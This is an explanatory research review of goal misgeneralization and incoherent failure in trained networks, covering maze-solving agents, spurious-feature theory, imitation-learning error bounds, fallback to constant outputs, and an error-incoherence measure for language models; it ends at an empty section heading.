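Trained networks can behave quite differently from linear models when cues conflict. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 cells at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, depending on the maze. A linear estimate of position would have averaged the two places, so a model of such an agent should describe a choice between them.

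### Earlier theory: why linear classifiers use the wrong cue

Linear models often give weight to a misleading cue even when the training data separate it from the right one. Researchers studied this in classifiers before Langosco and colleagues published their work on agents.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give the example of telling cows from camels. In the training images, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, but some stand on the other background. The background is a *spurious feature*, one that correlates with the right answer in training but may not elsewhere. The researchers deliberately studied tasks that should be easy, in which the animal's shape always gives the right answer. In the simplest such task, the linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between the classes ignores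 the background entirely, so they ask why classifiers in practice use it.

They found two reasons, one of which is the *geometric skew*. A classifier needs larger weights to separate many examples by shape than to separate a few, presumably because a larger set contains more awkward cases. It can keep its weights smaller overall by using the background for the majority and the shape mainly for the exceptions. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed for all the examples. Their Theorem 1 shows that the widest-gap classifier puts a weight of at least 1 − 2√r on the background. If r is 0.04, that weight is at least 0.6. Reversing an animal's background then lowers its score by at least 1.2, so the classifier misclassifies any example it had got right by only the minimum margin of 1.

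The *statistical skew* affects training by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. At first every example contributes about equally, so the examples with the common background push up the background's weight. Once the classifier gets examples right, they contribute very little, and correcting that weight becomes very slow. For the simplest task, suppose 90% of the animals have the usual background and training minimizes the exponential loss that the paper's theorem covers. A short calculation shows that the background's weight soon levels off near 1.1, while the shape's weight grows only with the logarithm of training time. The shape's weight takes about 100,000 units of time to reach ten times the background's, and almost six billion to reach twenty times. By then the classifier gets every training image right, even with the background reversed, but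 a background signal ten or twenty times as strong as in training could outweigh the shape.

Nagarajan and colleagues also proved that linear models don't rely on the spurious feature in these easy tasks when neither skew is present. They warn that harder tasks and nonlinear networks add further causes of such reliance.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies *ridge regression*, which fits a line to data while penalizing large weights. With plentiful data and no penalty, the fit puts almost no weight on the spurious feature. With a penalty, the fit relies on that feature, and under the paper's conditions the penalty that gives the best predictions on familiar data always brings in some of this reliance. The paper also shows that a certain kind of model with far more parameters than data points behaves as if it had a penalty even when the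 designers add none.

This applies to the tracking agent. Suppose that in training the target and landmark positions each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, data are unlimited, and the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of squared weights. The fit then gives the target a weight of 0.725 and the landmark a weight of 0.225. When the target is at 0 and the landmark at 10, the agent goes to 2.25, but without the penalty it would go to 0.

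This theory explains how a misleading cue comes to influence ĝ, but it doesn't cover whether an agent would still have the skills to act on ĝ, because a classifier takes no actions.

### Maze agents that choose between objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured what trained agents pursue when no object matches their training goal exactly. Each agent is a neural network that sees an image of an 8-by-8-cell maze and moves up, down, left or right. Each episode uses a new, randomly generated maze. Reaching a goal object, such as a red cross, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of −0.1, and the episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached a goal object.

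The goal objects came in three colors (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, either red or black, in any of the four shapes. Blue would have added little, since red and blue each occupy one color channel of the image. Their first analysis covers the resulting 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. They later added agents whose training mazes also contained a *distractor*, a second object that has no effect on the reward, for a total of 298.

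The tests added green and two new shapes, bringing the total to 24 objects. Each of the 276 possible pairs made one test environment. Every agent played 100 episodes in each environment, and Brown and Young recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it ran out of time without reaching either.

Nothing in training determines what these agents should do when they face, say, a green ring and a blue cross. They might have wandered, or chosen with no pattern from one pair to the next.

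### Do the choices fit a single ranking?

To test for a pattern, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is a strong assumption. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the scores differ by 1 in each pair and by 2 between A and C, so the model implies that it chooses A over C 88% of the time. The model cannot fit an agent that has these preferences but prefers C to A.

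They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, using the Elo method for rating chess players, and predicted the remaining quarter. In 89.73% of those remaining pairs, the agent reached the higher-scoring object more often. This figure excludes pairs in which the two rates differed by less than ten percentage points. Scores for a random walker would be fitted to noise and would predict its remaining choices about as well as a coin flip, so the result distinguishes these agents from random ones.

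A consistent ranking of objects doesn't show that the agents were competent, because an agent can fail to reach anything in most of its episodes and still show a consistent ranking in the rest. Running out of time was also scored as an option, and on average the objects scored below it. Agents typically did not pursue most objects, although agents trained on a greater variety of features pursued more.

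Researchers also use pairwise choices to measure the coherence of language models, with similar results and limits. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted scores to models' choices between outcomes and found that larger models had more consistent preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted seven models' choices in four subject areas and predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, but reports a gap between these preferences and how the models behave. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied outcomes in graded steps and could predict the preferences of 16 models well, yet many of the preferences did not rise consistently from one step to the next. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that several rankings describe a model's choices better than one. A single ranking can therefore be a useful summary of an agent's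 choices without capturing everything that drives them, and accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't measure how far the agent would go to get what it ranks highest.

### Shape, color and the random seed

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature by averaging the scores of all the objects with that feature. Shape generally mattered more than color. The cross had the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls are also black. But the order varied between agents. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had little preference for diamonds.

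Earlier experiments had suggested the opposite. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem, which matched the original goal in color but not shape, in 89% of 102 episodes.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause of that result by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler 5 by 5 maze. An agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. An agent that has learned to use the green grid can't see a red line there, so it prefers the yellow gem. If it meets a green line instead, it may well prefer the line, and so seem to care about shape. Among 100 agents that differed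 only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training levels, many chose the green line over the yellow gem and others chose the gem. On a plain black background, an agent's preference for the green line over the red line explained 56% of the variation in its choices between the gem and the red line. They concluded that an arbitrary choice of color grid drives much of the apparent preference for color over shape, though some agents didn't fit this account.

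Their method also helps measure capability and alignment separately, a problem that Mikulik left open in 2019. For every agent, Ramanauskas and Şimşek plotted which object it reached first against its average episode length. A trained agent needs about 4 steps in these mazes and a random one about 96. Most agents kept their skills and differed only in which object they went for. When the test line was blue, a color that yellow doesn't contain, some agents also lost skill. In another batch of 512 agents, all trained with the same procedure, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both lines had only one color.

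Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed. They argue that the large number of combinations serves a similar purpose to using several seeds, which is reasonable for averages over many agents. A claim about what a particular agent prefers would need more seeds.

### Early goals persist

Brown and Young found that agents kept preferences from the first stage of training rather than simply pursuing their most recent goal. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and also preferred crosses. On average, the two-stage agents showed the same pattern.

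When the two goals share a feature, the second stage strengthens it and interferes with learning the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more highly. It valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained on the red cross alone. Swapping the order of the two stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably, but only if the goals had something in common. (Training order as a general influence on which solution a learner finds is a subject for a later section.)

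Brown and Young point out the resemblance to classical conditioning in animals. In the effect known as blocking, an animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food.

### Latent policy gradients, step by step

Brown and Young built a small model of the learning process, called *latent policy gradients*, to predict such preferences from the training history alone. It replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the agent's network with ten *latent variables*, hidden quantities that represent what the agent has come to value.

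A list φ of ten zeros and ones describes each object, with one entry for each color and shape, so a red cross has ones at "red" and "cross". The object's score is v = φ·Sw, where w holds the latent variables and S, the *saliency matrix*, determines how fast the agent learns to value each feature and how much learning about one feature affects the values of others.

**Choosing.** The agent reaches object A with a probability proportional to e raised to A's score. Reaching no object is also an option, with a fixed score of 0, so

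P(A) = e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1)

**Training.** The model simulates training on a goal by raising w step by step in the direction that most increases

J = P + τ h(P)

where P is the probability of reaching the goal rather than nothing. The second term is the *entropy*, h(P) = −P ln P − (1 − P) ln(1 − P), which is largest when the outcome is most uncertain. Without it, the goal's score would keep rising forever. With it, the derivative of J with respect to P is

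1 + τ ln((1 − P)/P) = 1 − τv

which reaches 0 when the score v is 1/τ. The entropy term therefore sets how reliably a fully trained agent reaches its goal. A small τ means a high final score and a reliable agent.

**Moving to the nearest solution.** The direction of the updates depends only on the goal's features, so w moves in a straight line until it reaches the *hyperplane* (a flat plane generalized to more dimensions) where the goal's score equals 1/τ. It stops at the point on the hyperplane closest to where it started. A second stage of training then moves w from there to the nearest point on the second goal's hyperplane. Early goals persist because this stage changes only what the second goal requires.

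If a distractor is present, its features add a term that lowers its score, because the agent would miss the reward by choosing it.

Brown and Young fit S, τ and the starting value of w so that the simulated agents choose as the real agents did. All the agents share the same 57 fitted numbers.

### An illustration with a red cross

A simplified example, invented for this report, shows how the model predicts behavior from training. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, w starts at 0, and training stops when the goal's score is 4 (so τ is 0.25). An agent trained on a red cross then learns a value of 2 each for red and cross. In training mazes it reaches its goal with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 98%.

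In a maze with a red diamond and a blue cross, each object matches half of the goal and scores 2. Since e² is 7.39, the probability of reaching each one is 7.39/(7.39 + 7.39 + 1), or 47%, and the probability of reaching neither is 6%. If the maze contains a blue diamond and a green ring instead, neither object shares a feature with the goal. All the scores are then 0, and the model gives a probability of one third to each object and one third to failure.

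The same arithmetic gives the effects of training order. If an agent trains first on a red diamond, red and diamond each end up worth 2. When it then starts on a red cross, the cross already scores 2 for being red, and the nearest solution makes up the missing 2 points by adding 1 to red and 1 to cross. The agent ends with 3 for red, 2 for diamond and 1 for cross. Offered a blue cross and a blue diamond, it takes the diamond 67% of the time, the cross 24% and neither 9%, although it trained most recently on a cross. With the stages reversed, it would prefer the cross.

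In the fitted model, agents learn some features more easily than others. According to the published saliency matrix and Brown and Young's formula for an agent that starts from zero, training on a red cross gives two thirds of the goal's score to the cross and a third to red. Training on a red diamond gives 56% to red and 44% to diamond. This matches the two real agents' preferences. Among other cross-effects in the matrix, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, which never occurred in training, and lowers the value of rings. Each object is only 16 pixels wide, so some shapes may be hard for the network to distinguish.

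### How well it predicts

Brown and Young measured prediction error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed shares of the three outcomes. The divergence is 0 when the shares match and grows as they differ more. They compared the model with simpler ones, some of which ignore part of the training history.

| Model | Error, fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents |
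|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all three outcomes | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Uses only the last training stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Uses all stages but ignores their order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| A separate fitted score for each agent and object | 0.092 | not applicable |

The last row shows the best possible result for any model that gives each object one score per agent, but it needs 7,152 fitted numbers and makes no prediction from training. Latent policy gradients close nearly 80% of the gap between assigning equal chances and that limit. When Brown and Young fitted the model to three quarters of the training histories and tested it on the rest, the error was 0.153, almost the same as when they fitted it to all of them.

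The prediction from one-stage to two-stage agents is the strongest evidence that the model captures something about learning, because the model was fitted to agents that never had a second stage. The table gives less support to the idea that order matters. Ignoring order raises the error only slightly when the fit includes all agents, and Brown and Young accept that order effects explain little of the overall variation and that their model may not fully describe these effects. Adding interactions between pairs of features, such as an extra value for red crosses on top of the values of red and cross, did not help, although they simplified the saliency matrix in that version to limit the number of parameters.

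Part of the model's success comes from predicting how often agents reach neither object. Across all three outcomes, it picks the right direction of preference in 88% of the pairs that are not near-ties. When Brown and Young removed the failures and compared only the two objects, the figure fell to 79%. These results all come from one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze.

### Where the skill comes from

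The formula for choosing has no term for the walls, the distance to an object or the effects of the agent's moves. It assumes the agent can reach whatever it values and predicts only which object that will be. If someone reversed the controls of the agent trained on the red cross, the formula would still give 47% to each of the half-matching objects and 6% to failure, but a real agent would probably spend most episodes bumping into walls. The formula models ĝ from the tracking example and doesn't include b.

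The experiments couldn't have exposed this gap, because the test mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes and only the objects were new. The agents kept their skills and redirected them, as the tracking example predicts when the cue changes but the dynamics don't, so the experiments don't show which failure to expect when both change.

The model also counts failure as a preference. In the formula, an agent that times out has chosen the option with score 0. This fits an agent that sees a green ring, can reach it and has no interest in it. But an agent that fails incoherently, circling in a corner because an unfamiliar image confuses it, would give the same record. Because objects score below "nothing" on average, this ambiguity affects a large share of the data. Episode lengths of the kind that Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded wouldn't settle it alone, since both agents time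 out, but the agents' paths might. Adding the training goal next to the unfamiliar objects in the same maze might also help, since an agent that goes straight to its old goal can't be lost.

The training design probably explains much of the agents' competence. Each episode used a new maze, and Brown and Young say they randomized the mazes to make the agents' skills generalize as far as possible. The goal stayed the same object for all three million steps. This training rewarded learning to navigate in general, but it gave the agents no incentive to learn which feature of the goal mattered. If the maze had stayed fixed while the goal object changed constantly, with a cue indicating which object to reach, the agents might have learned to follow the cue anywhere but to navigate only that maze.

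## Models that predict incoherent failure

The planner and the tracking agent of the last two sections choose each action based on their current state, so one bad step doesn't make the next one worse. Many learning systems lack this protection. Theory, or at least measurement, suggests that some of them lose their skill in unfamiliar situations.

### Copying an expert

In *imitation learning*, a system learns to act from recordings of an expert instead of from rewards. The simplest method, *behavior cloning*, treats this as ordinary prediction and fits a rule that predicts the expert's action from the expert's situation. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that ordinary prediction assumes the system will meet the same kinds of input in use as in training, but a system's actions influence what it meets next.

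Suppose an expert always follows a 100-step path across an open field. A clone trained on recordings of the expert has a 99% chance of copying the expert at each step on the path, and otherwise steps off to one side. The recordings never show the expert off the path, so nothing in training determines what the clone does there. The probability that the clone completes all 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

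In the worst case, the clone never returns to the path after a mistake and loses every remaining step. The probability that it has left the path by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and summing this over the 100 steps gives an average of 37 lost steps. A longer path gives the clone more chances to make a mistake and leaves more steps to lose after it, so for short paths the loss grows roughly with the square of the length. With an error rate of ε and a path of length T, it is about εT²/2.

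A second walker slips just as often but can see the path, and it steps back on after each slip, losing two steps each time.

| Length of the path | Runs without a mistake | Steps lost if the walker can't return | Steps lost if it can | εT² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 20 | 82% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 200 | 13% | 114 | 4.0 | 400 |

Each walker completes the 100 steps without a mistake in 37% of its runs. In the other 63%, the first walker gets lost and the second arrives a little late.

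The last column is a general upper bound, stated in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). If each step costs between 0 and 1, and the clone differs from the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, then the clone's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most εT². The bound is twice the estimate above because ε is an average over the steps, and all the mistakes could fall on the first one. On a path of 20 steps, an average error rate of 1% allows a 20% chance of going wrong at the first step, which loses all 20 steps, so the expected loss is 4, which equals εT². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) adds that the loss can't exceed the length of the task, and attributes the squared growth to the "inability to get back on track".

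### What it takes to recover

Ross and colleagues also prove a smaller bound, uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the field, u is 2, so the bound for 100 steps is 2 instead of 100. If the expert couldn't recover either, u could be as large as T, and the bound would again grow with the square of T.

The smaller bound requires more than a forgiving environment, because ε must now be the clone's error rate in the situations that *the clone* gets into. The expert could easily step back onto the path, but the clone never saw anyone do it. Ross and colleagues therefore propose DAgger, in which the clone acts, the expert says what it would have done in each situation the clone reached, and the clone trains again on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, the data cover the clone's own mistakes. DAgger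 did better than earlier approaches in a racing game, in Super Mario Bros. and on a handwriting recognition benchmark.

DAgger helps only if the learner can recover from its mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, being able to query the expert gives no improvement over behavior cloning, presumably because in some tasks the learner cannot recover from a single mistake.

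The loss can also grow much faster than the square. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are quantities, such as the force of a motor, compounding error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations don't prevent this. In another invented example, a system's deviation x from its target grows by 10% per step if left alone, and an action u adds to it, so x′ = 1.1x + u. The expert uses u = −0.6x, which halves the deviation at each step. But if every demonstration starts exactly on target, the expert never acts, and the rule "do nothing" fits the data perfectly. If a clone learns this rule and starts with a deviation of 0.01, the deviation grows to about 138 after 100 steps.

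### Does compounding error produce incoherence?

The field was the same during the demonstrations and the clone's own walk. The clone's mistakes took it off-distribution, so this failure can happen without an external distribution shift. The theory also doesn't model goals. Its bounds count every step off the path equally, whether the clone is wandering in circles or walking toward a pond. Like Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem, they limit the size of the loss but don't determine whether the failure is incoherent or goal-directed.

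Predicting incoherence also requires assuming that a rule fitted only to the path gives arbitrary actions off it. That is plausible if the rule has memorized what to do at each landmark. But if the path runs straight north and the clone has learned to walk north, it will keep walking north after a slip and reach the far side of the field a step or so off. Similarly, a clone of an expert who always walked to a coin in cell 10 could well learn *go right*. When the coin moves, the clone makes no compounding errors and walks straight to the wrong end of the corridor.

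The prediction therefore applies best to systems that learned from narrow demonstrations, must act for a long time, and had no practice recovering from errors. Reinforcement learning usually provides some of that practice, because the agent has to deal with the results of its own errors during training. This is probably one reason agents such as Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun player and Brown and Young's maze runners stayed skillful while pursuing the wrong goals.

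### Falling back on a constant

A network that meets a strange input need not produce either a random answer or a competent wrong one. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift toward one fixed answer. That answer is close to the *optimal constant solution*, the best answer a network could give without looking at the input:

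c* = the constant c that minimizes (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ)

where the yᵢ are the N correct answers in the training data and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If the loss is squared error, c* is the average answer. For an ordinary classifier it is the share of each class in the training data, so if 70% of the training images show cats, the network will drift toward "cat, with probability 0.7".

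Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text. The shifts included blurred faces, photographs replaced by sketches, skin lesions from patients in other countries, and product reviews by other customers. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it from the training data, and scored the result from 0.5 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly distinguishable). Predictions generally came closer to the constant as the score rose, for both image and text networks and for three losses. To strengthen the shift in the product reviews, they kept only misclassified test examples, which may have favored uncertain predictions.

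Some of the networks predicted both a value and its uncertainty. On unfamiliar inputs the predicted uncertainty rose toward the constant, so the outputs were not simply shrinking toward zero.

The explanation starts from what a network does at each layer. It multiplies a list of numbers φ, its internal representation of the input, by a matrix of weights W and adds a fixed list b, the *bias* terms, which don't depend on the input:

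output of the layer = Wφ + b

Each layer of a network multiplies its input representation φ by a weight matrix W and adds a bias term, followed by a simple nonlinear function. In a trained network, W responds strongly only to a few directions, those that mattered for the training data. The representation of an unfamiliar input lies largely outside those directions, so Wφ is small, and it shrinks from layer to layer. The final output therefore comes almost entirely from the bias terms. When Kang and colleagues set the representation near the end of their networks to zero, the output was close to the optimal constant, the single prediction that minimizes average training loss when the input is ignored.

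Their theory covers a simplified case, a deep network with a single bias term, trained to separate two classes. In this case, training pushes each layer toward responding to only one direction, so a strange input can easily fail to trigger a response. The bias term ends up proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the examples nearest the boundary between the classes. If those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole dataset, the bias term approximates the best constant prediction.

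### A constant can look like either failure

The behavior that the constant produces depends on the loss. Kang and colleagues tested networks on images from ten classes, with a reward of +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Guessing has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right is above 80%. One network learned to predict the reward of each choice. Its best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining, so it declined more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier never learned that it could decline, and its constant was a guess, so it kept guessing. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor's advantage grew as the images became less familiar.

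Kang and colleagues leave agents that act over many steps to later research, but the corridor suggests how such agents might behave. Suppose a network outputs the probability of stepping right. In the original training, the coin was always in cell 10 and every correct step was to the right, so the best constant output is 1. A network that falls back on this constant behaves exactly like *go right*. If the coin had been at either end equally often in training, the best constant output would be 0.5, and the same network would behave like the random walker.

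When an agent has separate parts, its behavior depends on which part falls back on a constant output. If a planner's reward model gives every state the same value, the planner moves at random, as it did in the corridor without the lamp. If the tracking agent's estimate of the target falls back on the average position in training, the agent walks smoothly to that point and stays there. A constant output is a third kind of failure in a network that makes single predictions, but an observer watching an agent could easily mistake it for incoherent failure or competent pursuit of a proxy goal.

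### When networks don't fall back

Kang and colleagues report exceptions. Images deliberately altered to fool a classifier produce larger representations than normal ones, and the predictions move away from the constant. The second exception arose accidentally, in a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions fell back toward the constant when the photographs were blurred, but it predicted older and older ages when Kang and colleagues added speckled noise. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, it behaved as one would expect of a network using a proxy, because the noise strengthened the cue it relied on.

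This suggests that the prediction applies when an input no longer activates the features a network learned to use, as with heavy blur, and the network falls back on a constant output. In the corridor with the coin in cell 2, only one object's position is unfamiliar to the agent, so most of its features probably still respond. Levels that reveal a proxy tend to be like this, since the proxy has to be present for the agent to pursue it.

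*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) shows, with theory and toy problems, that the predictions of standard networks can "explode" outside the training domain. A single *layer normalization*, a step that rescales the activity in a layer to a standard size, prevents this. The paper gives the example of a controller that sets a robot arm's voltages from camera images and receives pixels brighter than any in training. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) reports that networks give unpredictable answers to inputs that the training distribution could never produce. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs made the answers much more predictable.

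*Exactness at Inference* (2026) tries to reconcile outputs that diverge off-distribution with outputs that tend toward a constant. A common type of network computes a function made of straight pieces and extends the last piece beyond the data, so its output grows without limit. This growth requires an unbounded output and no normalization. A classifier's probabilities can't diverge, and a network with high-dimensional inputs tends toward the constant. This explanation can't be complete, because the networks that Kang and colleagues trained without normalization showed the same shrinking representations as the others. The kind of shift probably matters too. Kang and colleagues' theory limits the size of the inputs, and rotating a digit doesn't make it any larger, whereas the robot's camera received values beyond the familiar range.

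An exploding voltage is an incoherent failure that someone will notice. *Exactness at Inference* considers a constant output more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible, middling answer raises less suspicion.

### A measure of inconsistency

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether very capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They measured which kind of error dominates in large language models, rather than studying a particular mechanism such as compounding error or the fallback to a constant. They did most of the work in an Anthropic fellowship program.

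They put the same question to the same model at least 30 times, varying the random seed and in some tests also the worked examples in the prompt. The average error then splits into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. *Variance* is how much the individual answers scatter around their own average. The *error-incoherence* over a set of questions is

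error-incoherence = (sum of the variances) / (sum of the errors)

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors cancel out completely on average.

The table gives an example with four invented models and a multiple-choice question with four options. In one version of the measure, each answer is written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. The error is the squared distance from the correct answer, so every wrong answer has an error of 2. For multiple choice, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on the logarithms of probabilities, and report similar results with both.

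| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Every option equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right half the time, otherwise one particular wrong option | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right 99% of the time, otherwise one particular wrong option | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

Pure guessing scores only 0.5. The most accurate model scores highest, even though its rare mistakes are always the same.

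### Transformers that imitate an optimizer

The controlled experiment asks whether a network becomes a good optimizer before or after it learns the right objective. Hägele and colleagues wrote a program that walks downhill on a bowl-shaped function,

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is a point in four dimensions, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A sets the bowl's shape. The *condition number* is 50, which means that the bowl curves 50 times as strongly in its steepest direction as in its shallowest. The program always takes a step of length 0.005 in a downhill direction.

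Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 walks of 4,096 steps each, from random starting points, and wrote the positions and steps as strings of digits. They trained *transformers*, the type of network that language models use, to predict each step from the current position. The networks had from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. In the test, each network took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 new starting points, working from its own earlier outputs. The researchers measured how far the final points were from the bottom of the bowl on average (bias) and how much they scattered (variance).

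Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster, so the errors of the largest networks consisted mostly of variance. In every network, error-incoherence rose with the number of steps. The smallest networks eventually lost the trajectory and stalled, which kept their variance lower. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the correct objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

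This is behavior cloning with an optimizer as the expert. The networks trained on the program's positions and then had to work from their own, so the theory of compounding error predicts the growing scatter. But the experiment has only one objective. No second bowl matched the first during training and differed from it later, so no network could have learned a proxy. When a small network ends up in the wrong place, it is because its arithmetic is inaccurate. Critics of the paper therefore dispute that the shrinking bias is evidence of how soon a system learns the right goal.

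### Results on language models

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested models released earlier that year: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models of different sizes. The tests were difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), real software repairs checked by automatic tests (SWE-bench), and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being modified.

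**Reasoning length.** These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the average length of this reasoning and found that error-incoherence rose with length in nearly every test. In SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. They call this their most robust finding.

They also compared attempts at the same question, separating those with longer reasoning than the model's median from those with shorter. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent but about equally accurate. By contrast, instructing a model to reason more improved accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced error-incoherence.

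**Model size and difficulty.** Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors also became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call this second trend noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 gave broadly similar results, except that Llama 3's errors did not become less consistent with size on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

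Averaging the answers from several attempts by o4-mini reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and left bias unchanged. For a model whose error is half bias and half variance, averaging 32 attempts would reduce error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.03. Averaging is hard to do with actions in the world, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues give two reasons to expect such results. The first is that variance accumulates over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it, as in the example of the field and the path. They also argue that a language model is by nature a *dynamical system*, something that moves from state to state by fixed rules, and that only a vanishingly small share of such systems steadily optimize one objective. By the same reasoning, training should not find systems that write grammatical English, since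 they are also a vanishingly small share, but it does. Like the corridor example with randomly drawn policies, the argument treats training as a random draw, which no learning method is.

### How much the measure can bear

The most common criticism is that error-incoherence is a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 scores 0.999, even though it almost never errs. One can reply that the ratio was meant to describe what errors look like, not how often they occur, and that a system whose wrong goals vary between attempts is less dangerous than one that always pursues the same wrong goal. The table above weakens that reply. A model that does its job in 99 runs out of 100 and competently pursues one particular wrong goal in the other scores 0.99, and the title "hot mess" would describe it badly.

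The paper's claim that larger models are more incoherent is also weaker than it first sounds. Its abstract says this happens "in several settings", but critics count most of the comparisons between language models of different sizes as showing unchanged or *more* consistent errors in the larger ones. On MMLU, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. The clearest evidence for the claim comes from the imitated optimizer and from a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent generally ranked as less coherent. But the coherence question asked both whether an entity pursues a single fixed goal and whether it undermines itself, so a company could rank as less coherent for having many aims, even if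 it doesn't undermine itself. In a later summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent", which seems right.

Reasoning length is a better-supported predictor, but its correlation with incoherence doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model less coherent. Harder questions also get longer reasoning, and comparing attempts at the same question solves only part of this problem. A long chain of reasoning could still make more of the wrong options look plausible than a short one, whichever model does the reasoning. Cause and effect may also run the other way, if a model that is undecided between two answers takes longer to settle on one.

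The measure also pools errors that have different causes. A model may forget an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look up a fact it needed, or have all the information it needs and weigh it badly. One proposal for separating these causes is to repeat the instruction just before the decision and let the model ask for information. If the error disappears, the model had forgotten or had not looked. If the error persists, the model weighed the information badly, which is the only one of the three causes that has much to do with its goals.

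### Do these results concern proxy goals?

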